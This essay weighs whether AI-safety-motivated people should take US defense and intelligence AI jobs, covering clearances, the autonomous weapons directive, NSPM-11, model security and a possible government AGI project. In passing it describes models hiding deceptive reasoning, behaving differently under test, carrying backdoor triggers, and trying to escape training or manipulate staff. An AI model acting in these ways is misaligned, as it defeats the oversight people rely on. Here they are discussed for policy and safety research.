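# Whether people motivated by AI safety should take defense and intelligence AI jobs

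## The question and the kinds of job it concerns

Armed forces and intelligence agencies employ people to build, buy, test, secure, study and write rules for artificial intelligence. Some people who could fill these jobs chose their careers mainly to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from AI, including harm from humans losing control of very capable systems. These safety-motivated people disagree about whether to take the jobs. Most of the evidence in the debate is American, and some of it, especially on contracts and secrecy rules, may not apply in other countries.

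A machine-learning researcher who worries about losing control of AI might have two job offers. In an AI office at the US Department of Defense, the researcher would test language models before analysts and commanders use them on secret networks. At a civilian safety group, the researcher would study deceptive behavior in the same kinds of model and publish the findings. The defense job would put the researcher close to decisions that few outsiders ever see, but the work could also contribute to air strikes. The civilian job would leave the researcher free to speak, though perhaps without reaching the people who make the decisions.

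### Who does the work

Many of the American jobs are in or around the Department of Defense. Since September 2025 the department has also used the title Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes as a secondary designation under an executive order. Only Congress can change the legal name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's central AI office, until recently the Chief Digital and AI Office and now the Super Intelligence Office, runs the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir for command and for combining intelligence. The department also includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, and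 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research.

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for them. Some relevant work happens in civilian bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for national security risks. A great deal also happens at contractors, so an engineer who works on Maven at Palantir has a defense AI job for the purposes of this question.

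Commercial developers make the most capable models, which now run on classified networks. In a May 2026 press release, the Defense Department, using the name War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI there "for lawful operational use". The approval covers networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), though some of the companies had yet to finalize their contracts. Anthropic's Claude had already reached classified networks through Maven before the company and the department fell out over limits on use. By September, Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The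 researcher's two offers therefore concern much the same technology but differ in who reads the results.

### What each job produces

Engineers who build targeting systems write software that turns sensor data into possible targets. One such system, Maven, processes imagery and full-motion video, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, and its users are soldiers trained as operators and the commanders they serve. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system. Engineers who build surveillance software do comparable work for intelligence analysts. Their programs transcribe and sort intercepted messages, for example, or track a person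 across many cameras.

Testers produce evidence about whether a system works as intended, before and during its use. This work and its documentation fall under the broader term assurance, and officials use the results to decide whether to buy a system or put it into service. Congress has created much of this work. Section 1533 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 orders a team from across the Defense Department to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The team must assess the major systems by 2028 and disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. A separate section requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for publicly available models in classified settings.

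*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, recommends a more demanding kind of test. A team plays the part of a model working against its operators. The team gets the access such a model might have, for example to email or code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards miss. This is close to the work in the researcher's civilian offer, and it is a large part of why the defense offer is tempting.

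Security specialists protect the models and the computers they run on. They produce access controls, vulnerability reports and supplier rules, which system administrators and AI developers apply. The same act requires a department-wide policy on threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data, and jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's restrictions. It also directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states.

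A program manager at DARPA or IARPA defines a research problem, invites proposals and picks the teams to fund, and may write no software. University and company researchers do the research, and the agencies hope to use the results. CNAS wants both agencies, along with the civilian National Science Foundation, to fund alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. It argues that competition discourages the leading developers from funding enough of this research themselves.

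Analysts of foreign AI programs assess what rival states have built and are likely to build next. Senior officials read these assessments when they decide how fast their own side must move, so a dry estimate of a Chinese model's abilities has more influence than it might seem to.

Policy staff draft reports to Congress, as well as the directives and contract terms that commanders, purchasing officials and suppliers follow. One current venue for this work is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior defense officials. According to the legal publication Lawfare, its tasks include forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries and forming policy on the risks of advanced systems up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The law gave the department until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee,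 and a report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Drafts of the next year's act cover autonomous weapons policy, AI procurement and adversaries' AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Contract wording can matter as much as a directive. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a term, which someone in government had to accept, that limits deliberate surveillance of US nationals and people in the United States, including through personal data bought on the open market.

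### Security clearances

Any of these jobs may require a security clearance, which is a federal agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) lists three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, ranked by how much damage a leak would do. Two further categories, one for intelligence sources and methods and one for especially sensitive programs, restrict access more tightly. Even people with a Top Secret clearance can see only the classified information they need for their job.

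Candidates can get a security clearance only if an agency sponsors them for a specific position. With rare exceptions, they must also be US citizens, which closes most of these posts to a large part of the world's AI safety researchers. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the candidate fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check it, and an official weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, personal finances and drug use. Some intelligence posts also require a polygraph. Candidates must report close or continuing foreign contacts, though no country is on a blacklist. Marijuana use counts as illegal even where state law permits it.

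Before seeing anything classified, the new employee signs a nondisclosure agreement. Checks then continue for as long as the person works in government. Getting a clearance can take several months or longer. At CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for one in September 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CNAS proposes that agencies clear outside experts in advance and keep them on standby for a crisis. A researcher could then accept the civilian offer and still be available later.

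### The case for and the case against

The case for taking the job runs like this:

1. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will shape how people build and use powerful AI.
2. People who work inside these institutions can change what the institutions do, in ways that reduce the risk.
3. This person would do more to reduce the risk than whoever would otherwise hold the post.
4. So this person should take it.

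The first premise has the most support. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. Two months earlier, the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Outside researchers can hardly improve measures they are not allowed to see.

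For the second premise, CNAS gives an example of what expertise could change. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. A purchasing office might sensibly reject any model that shows such reasoning. But developers could then train the models to keep their written reasoning clean, which would hide the deception without removing it. A tester who knew this research would write a different rule, but the premise depends on whether a superior would adopt it.

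The third premise concerns counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. It is weak when the person is highly replaceable, meaning that another candidate would do much the same work. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on how the person's counterfactual impact in this job compares with their impact in other jobs. The researcher might do better than the next candidate at the defense office, but outperform the next candidate by more at the civilian group.

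The case against has four premises:

1. The work contributes to serious wrongs, such as unjust killing and unlawful surveillance.
2. The work makes dangerous AI systems arrive, spread or win trust sooner.
3. The work strengthens the belief that AI is a race between states in which coming second is the main danger.
4. Secrecy and dependence on the institution leave the insider unable to object effectively.
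5. So this person should decline.

Maven's strike figures show how directly this work can contribute to killing, though whether the killing is wrong depends on the war and the target. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the Iran war illegal and criticized the department for expanding its use of AI while releasing no meaningful information about contractual safeguards. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". People opposed to taking the job can read that line as a fair description of the employer, while people in favor can read it as the reason the employer needs a better tester. The May announcement of the classified-network agreements, with its aim of an "AI-first fighting force", gives an example of the language a new employee would encounter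 at work. The nondisclosure agreement is a real constraint on objecting, but it covers classified information and does not forbid arguing with a superior.

The case for taking these jobs fails if any one of its premises fails. The case against has three separate reasons, complicity, speed and race thinking, and any of them might be sufficient on its own if it were strong enough. Its premise about silence mainly weakens the opposing claim that insiders can change things.

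### Three questions, and two kinds of refusal

People who argue about these jobs often conflate whether a job is permissible, whether it does the most good, and whether it suits the person who has the offer, though the answers can differ. Writing security guidance at the NSA might be permissible for almost anyone and still do less good than a civilian job. Building targeting software might, by some calculation, prevent more deaths than it causes, but a person could still hold that it is wrong to help kill people who have not forfeited their right not to be attacked. Some consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would not separate permissibility from doing the most good, because they think the only permissible act is the one that does the most good. Most other moral views treat these as separate questions.

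Personal fit can settle a decision by itself, since a researcher who cannot get a clearance cannot take a post that requires one. A researcher who does excellent work with good tools and open discussion may also do mediocre work without them, in which case the estimate of how much good they would do in the job should be lower. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a paid AI model at home took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents.

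People who argue for taking the job focus mainly on how much good it would do, while those who object to complicity ask first whether taking it is permissible. The two sides can argue for a long time without answering each other, because the objectors deny that adding up consequences is the right way to decide.

Refusals differ in the same way. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with those of researchers who had quit for fear that AI might turn against humanity. Different facts would bring the two groups back to AI work. Someone who fears extinction might refuse to build autonomous hacking agents but gladly help the NSA stop the theft of models, whatever war the country is fighting. Someone who objects to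 a present war may refuse both jobs because each supports the institution that wages it. Progress on alignment would not reassure the war's opponent, at least in CNAS's narrow sense, where an aligned system pursues its operators' intended objectives, because a targeting system that follows orders perfectly would still attack targets that the opponent thinks are wrong.

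## What people inside can change about military AI rules and security

The case for taking a defense AI job assumes that insiders can change what an institution does. That assumption has three parts: insiders write good rules, the rules change decisions, and the rules outlast a change of leadership. The American record supports the first part fairly well. There is little evidence for the second, partly because the Department of Defense publishes so little about its decisions. The third is true of some rules but not others.

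### Where an insider has a hand on the outcome

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that can find and attack enemy vehicles after it loses its radio link. Staff begin by writing requirements. A requirement to destroy vehicles leads to a different design than a requirement to attack only inside an area the commander has drawn and give up after 20 minutes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. That favors the second design, but someone still has to turn the rule into numbers that engineers can build to.

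Contracting staff then settle what the supplier owes the government, including how much testers may see of the model and its training data. They also decide who approves updates. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Whoever writes this into a contract has to decide whether a patch that removes a dangerous behavior counts as a material modification, and how quickly the government must respond when a supplier wants to install one. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, so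 there will be many such clauses to draft.

Testers need a failure threshold, and a stricter one requires more trials. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the drone attacks the wrong thing in fewer than one engagement in a hundred. If trials are independent and resemble real use, a drone with failure rate *p* gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01, that probability falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a threshold of one failure in a thousand, they need 2,995. The directive doesn't set a number. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

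Changing a model can also mean testing it again from the start. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that armed forces have good reason to retrain models on new battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the data can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace.

Senior officials then decide whether the evidence is good enough to field the drone. Their staff advise them on questions such as whether simulated trials should count and whether the mock enemy tried hard enough to jam and deceive the system. A specialist who knows that some models behave differently when they recognize a test could change that advice. Only federal employees and active-duty service members can join the group that supports these reviews.

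Two other kinds of influence extend beyond any single weapon. Program managers at the research agencies choose which problems to fund, and security engineers decide who can access a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model.

### The autonomous weapons directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Paul Scharre, a civilian official in the department's policy office, had led the group that drafted it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who ran the department's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, led the revision issued in January 2023. Scharre and Horowitz both had a large influence on the text from inside the department. But they were specialists in defense policy, so their record is only indirect evidence about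 people who join because they fear losing control of AI.

The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A service that wants to build one needs two approvals. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that:

- the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force
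- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- plans exist for realistic testing
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a system is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research among the three reviewing officials, who check what the tests and training have demonstrated. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

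Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming objects. Many weapons that shoot down drones probably fall into this second group. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since moved to shorten the other approvals for them. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

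People often think the directive is stricter than it is. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Yet in June 2026 a defense official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human action.

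Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credited the department with taking process seriously but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. That seems fair. The directive is detailed and sensible as a procedure for catching weapons that malfunction, but it puts few limits on what a working weapon may do.

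The directive's effect on decisions is much harder to establish. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had ever triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Program managers may have kept operators in control to avoid the review, in which case the directive changed a good deal even though no review took place. Or perhaps nobody was ready to build a weapon that needed one. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

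The revision may have made approval easier. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart and a working group to advise program offices, which turned a vague process into one a manager could follow, and that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers the go-ahead. If Klare is right, the insiders did change practice, though not in a way that someone who wanted fewer autonomous weapons would have welcomed.

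The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it. Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS reports that the strike drew scrutiny to the use of AI models in finding targets. Tests of whether a missile selects the right object would not have caught that kind of error. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Changing that one definition would bring much more software under review, and people inside the department draft the definitions.

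### Ethical principles and hidden triggers

The department's five ethical principles for AI began with outside advisers. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended them in 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. They apply to the department's AI in general:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise judgment and remain answerable for how they build and use AI.
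- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- *Reliable*: each system has defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

Principles like these can easily go unenforced. Insiders gave them some force in 2023, when the revised weapons directive required senior reviewers to check each AI-enabled weapon against them before development and again before fielding. Checking requires staff, but the office the department chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported these figures in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*,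 drawing on a review by Congress's auditors. Three people can hardly have examined much of what a department of that size was buying. A safety-motivated applicant could see the seven vacancies as an opportunity, or as a sign that the leadership had little interest in getting the work done.

TrojAI, an IARPA program, is an example of influence through research funding. Jeff Alstott, a program manager there, launched it in 2019 to find hidden triggers in AI models, also called trojans or backdoors. An attacker who can tamper with training data might teach an image classifier to recognize tanks correctly except when a tank has a certain patch painted on it. Ordinary tests would miss the flaw because testers would not know which patch to use.

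The program paid research teams to build detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, scored them on collections of clean and tampered models. Some detectors searched for a small change to the input that would flip a model's answer on many examples. Others looked for patterns in the weights that suggested tampering. Later rounds covered language models as well as image classifiers. Detectors that did well on one type of model or trigger could do poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the program did not produce a general test that a buyer could run.

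This is close to what the researcher with two offers wants to study. A model with a hidden trigger behaves well under test and badly afterward, as a deceptive model might, though deception can arise without anyone planting it. TrojAI helped build a research field, and its published test models and methods remain available regardless of who runs the Pentagon. But it is hard to point to a fielding decision that one of its detectors changed.

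### What outlasted the change of leadership

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programs would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth justified the cut in a memo, saying the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require.

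The AI Acceleration Strategy followed in January 2026. It accepted the risks of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed and set a goal of giving users new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treated testing and certification as possible obstacles and allowed officials to waive requirements not imposed by statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department also ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That order led to the clash with Anthropic.

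In June, the president issued NSPM-11, a memorandum that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from governance first to speed first. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the weapons directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still described the two senior reviews as current policy.

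So the directive has survived, at least on paper and for now, and so has the duty to test. NSPM-11 calls for "rigorous" testing and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the 2020 principle that AI should be governable. It also keeps commanders accountable and prioritizes research on reliability and control.

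Other protections have weakened. The operational testers still have their legal duties but have lost about half their staff. The ethical principles are still in the directive, but there are very few staff to apply them. NSPM-11 forbids embedding "ideological bias" but has no counterpart to the 2020 commitment to minimize unintended bias in general. It also has much less than the 2020 principles on whether staff can understand and audit a system.

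NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance less than two years after President Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024. The guidance had prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and had required agencies to assess the risks of other high-impact uses.

A rule's legal form clearly affected its chances of lasting. A president can rescind a presidential memorandum, and a secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Insiders who want rules to last therefore have reason to help lawmakers copy the best parts of a directive into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defense policy act for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and would write some of the directive's testing rules into statute, including a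 duty to report incidents to Congress. The draft also requires appropriate human judgment in planning attacks but does not explain what that means. A statute also does not guarantee the capacity to carry it out, since Hegseth could halve the testing office without repealing the law that established it.

Much may depend on Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that Hegseth proposed in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its organizers want it to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission emphasizes building large numbers of cheap systems quickly. The organizers wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary can delegate existing authorities.

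### Whether staff only carry out orders

These events support a serious objection to the idea that staff can exert influence from inside, which is that political leaders set the direction and staff carry it out. On this view, Scharre and Horowitz succeeded because their superiors wanted a policy on autonomous weapons. When later superiors wanted speed, the people who had built careers around careful testing could not stop them. A safety-motivated person who joined the testing office in 2024 might have lost the job a year later.

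The usual reply is that a policy's effect often depends on how it is implemented, including details that no defense secretary decides, such as the number of test runs for each drone. The directive's history partly supports this, since the senior review had existed for a decade before Horowitz's office turned it into a procedure that managers could follow. The current text still leaves officials considerable discretion. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the reviewers considered. When a supplier retrains a target-recognition model every few weeks, an official has to decide whether the new version differs substantially. A strict reading could require another review after a major retraining, while a loose one might allow years of changes under the original approval.

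Staff also have room to shape definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the pending update is a chance to tighten the definitions of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", because people routinely confuse them, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use the weapons. NSPM-11 also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The president has asked for rigor, but the staff who write those methods will decide how rigorous they are.

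The reply shows that the posts matter, but an official who wants to move fast has the same discretion as one who wants to be careful. Superiors can also overrule a strict reading of the rules if it delays something they care about. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. If it has none, nobody in the group has the job of making sure this discretion is used well.

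Insiders probably succeed most when commanders have their own reasons to want the same thing. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the new directive because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it fields. That priority would help explain why the language on testing and control survived while the limits on particular uses did not. Commanders don't want a drone that attacks friendly troops or a model that secretly works against its operators. They may see less to gain from a rule that forbids a useful kind of surveillance.

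Wood and Hamilton's proposal relies on this sort of shared interest. They want legal and operational advisers to work inside defense companies from the start of a project, so that firms find a flaw before they have built several versions on top of it. Companies could ignore the advice, but a firm that expects a strict review later has a reason to listen. The advisers' influence would therefore depend on other insiders keeping the review strict.

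### Securing models against theft

Security work seems more likely to last, because the Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to keep other states from stealing military AI, even though they disagreed about how much to restrain it. The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 under President Biden, and NSPM-11 gave the center a larger role in 2026 under President Trump. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as combining faster adoption with protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The NSA and other agencies are to form partnerships with willing AI companies through the center. These partnerships may involve sharing intelligence on threats, running mock attacks together, helping to vet personnel and strengthening the defenses of data centers.

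Preventing theft can reduce risk in several ways. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Theft also gives dangerous capabilities to more people, some of them less careful. And a developer that believes a rival is about to steal its work has less reason to pause for testing, because a pause would offer no protection. These benefits do not depend on whether the current defense secretary shares the values of people motivated by safety, which makes security work attractive to those who distrust the leadership.

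Better security also protects a state's lead, and the value of that lead depends on what the state does with it. A government could use the extra time to test its systems properly or negotiate limits with rivals, but it could also build autonomous weapons faster than anyone can respond. Tight security can keep out independent researchers as well as spies. Rivals that cannot see inside a closed program may also assume the worst and speed up their own work.

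Some security tasks raise more concerns than others. NSPM-11 singles out distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers, copying much of its ability without touching the weights. Blocking these attacks can stop people from making cheap copies without safeguards, but it also protects the original developer's commercial position, and the monitoring may collect a lot of information about ordinary users. Hardening a data center against sabotage raises fewer of these problems and would still be useful if the government later decided to slow down. Outsiders can almost never verify that this work succeeded, because agencies seldom announce thefts they prevented.

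## Preparing for a government-run AGI project

Some people would take a defense AI job even if they expected to change little in it now. They think the US government may one day run the development of AGI itself, as it ran the building of the atomic bomb, and they want safety-motivated people to be inside when that happens. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state will take control of the most advanced AI development.
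2. The safety posts in its project will go to people who already have clearances and the trust of officials.
3. The people in those posts will have real authority.
4. Preparing for the project does not itself make it likelier or more reckless.

The argument works only if all four hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who thinks each of the first three is 70 percent likely, assuming the ones before it hold, should think there is only about a 34 percent chance that all three hold.

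### Whether a state will take control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the American government to respond as it did to Covid, when officials did too little for weeks and then a great deal at once. The trigger might be an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs. The labs would then merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His main reasons are that no company can protect its models from a determined state, and that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world.

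The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a similar idea first among its 32 recommendations that November. The commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and all 12 members approved the report. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would still do much of the building. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves orders for them to the front of a supplier's queue.

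State control could take other forms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions, and leaves open how likely centralization is. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, perhaps through a joint venture. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a more coercive route through the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere, without nationalizing any company, by reserving enough computing power for its own project. Lawyers dispute whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

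By December 2026 none of this had happened. Private companies still build the most capable models, though officials are much more involved than they were in 2024. In August, while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton now leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's engagement with AI. The job also puts him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, DiMolfetta reports.

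*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also says that the administration's current approach in effect requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Congress may go further. Three House members from both parties published an outline for AI safety legislation in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The resulting draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast capabilities grow. Two competing bills would leave the testing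 to independent organizations. None of the three bills is law, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

These measures would let the state stop a company's model without building its own. Skeptics of premise 1 think the state has little reason to do more. Governments that wanted atomic bombs had to learn to make them, but they can buy AI weapons from contractors. Competition between states is also mostly economic, and supporting domestic AI companies probably does more for growth than creating a government rival to them.

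The record so far fits the skeptics' view fairly well. The Defense Department got its most capable models in 2026 by signing agreements with suppliers. Even at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory that grew out of the Manhattan Project, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) recommended closer partnerships with AI companies. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, said this would follow the country's existing practice with other technologies. It also noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single $100 billion computer.

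But a government cannot buy binding safety rules or a treaty from a contractor, and it would probably intervene if AI systems began causing steadily worse accidents. These are good reasons to expect a more active state, though weaker reasons to expect a state-run project, because regulators and negotiators could do most of this work.

People have started to argue about whether the government should own AI companies outright. Ackerman (2026) called for this in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Four months earlier, the R Street Institute had argued the opposite in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A takeover could still come quickly after a serious attack or theft, and Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. But on current evidence, the government seems more likely to approve and inspect frontier AI than to run its development.

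### The safety posts and who would fill them

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features for a centralized US project, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Several of these features would need trained people or finished research on the project's first day.

| Feature | How it would work | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
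| Reporting and dissent | Teams report on a schedule, after set increases in computing power, and when a listed capability appears. A panel resolves staff objections. | Tests for the listed capabilities, and stronger whistleblower law |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run. Longer halts need more senior approval. | Agreed danger thresholds and tests that detect them |
| Board | Technical experts approve or block training and internal use. | An act of Congress and qualified candidates |
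| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe. | People who understand both AI and auditing, who are rare |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights. | Analysts of foreign AI programs |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check that states obey limits on AI. | Early research, which needs less secrecy |
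| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in AI research. | A research agenda for using AI to improve safety |

Suppose an engineer suspects that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board makes the final decision.

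To restart, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. A supermajority of the board has to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models far beyond those of 2025, and therefore concludes that pauses are likely.

A board would be of little use unless its members could already tell a strong safety case from a weak one, because they could hardly learn the subject during an emergency. The pause rule needs fewer specialists, since Congress or the project's leaders could give every employee the right to stop a run, but employees would still have to know what to look for.

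Posts in such a project would matter, and secrecy gives insiders a head start on getting them. A clearance can take months, so a government in a hurry may choose people who already have one. Aschenbrenner expects the core team to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

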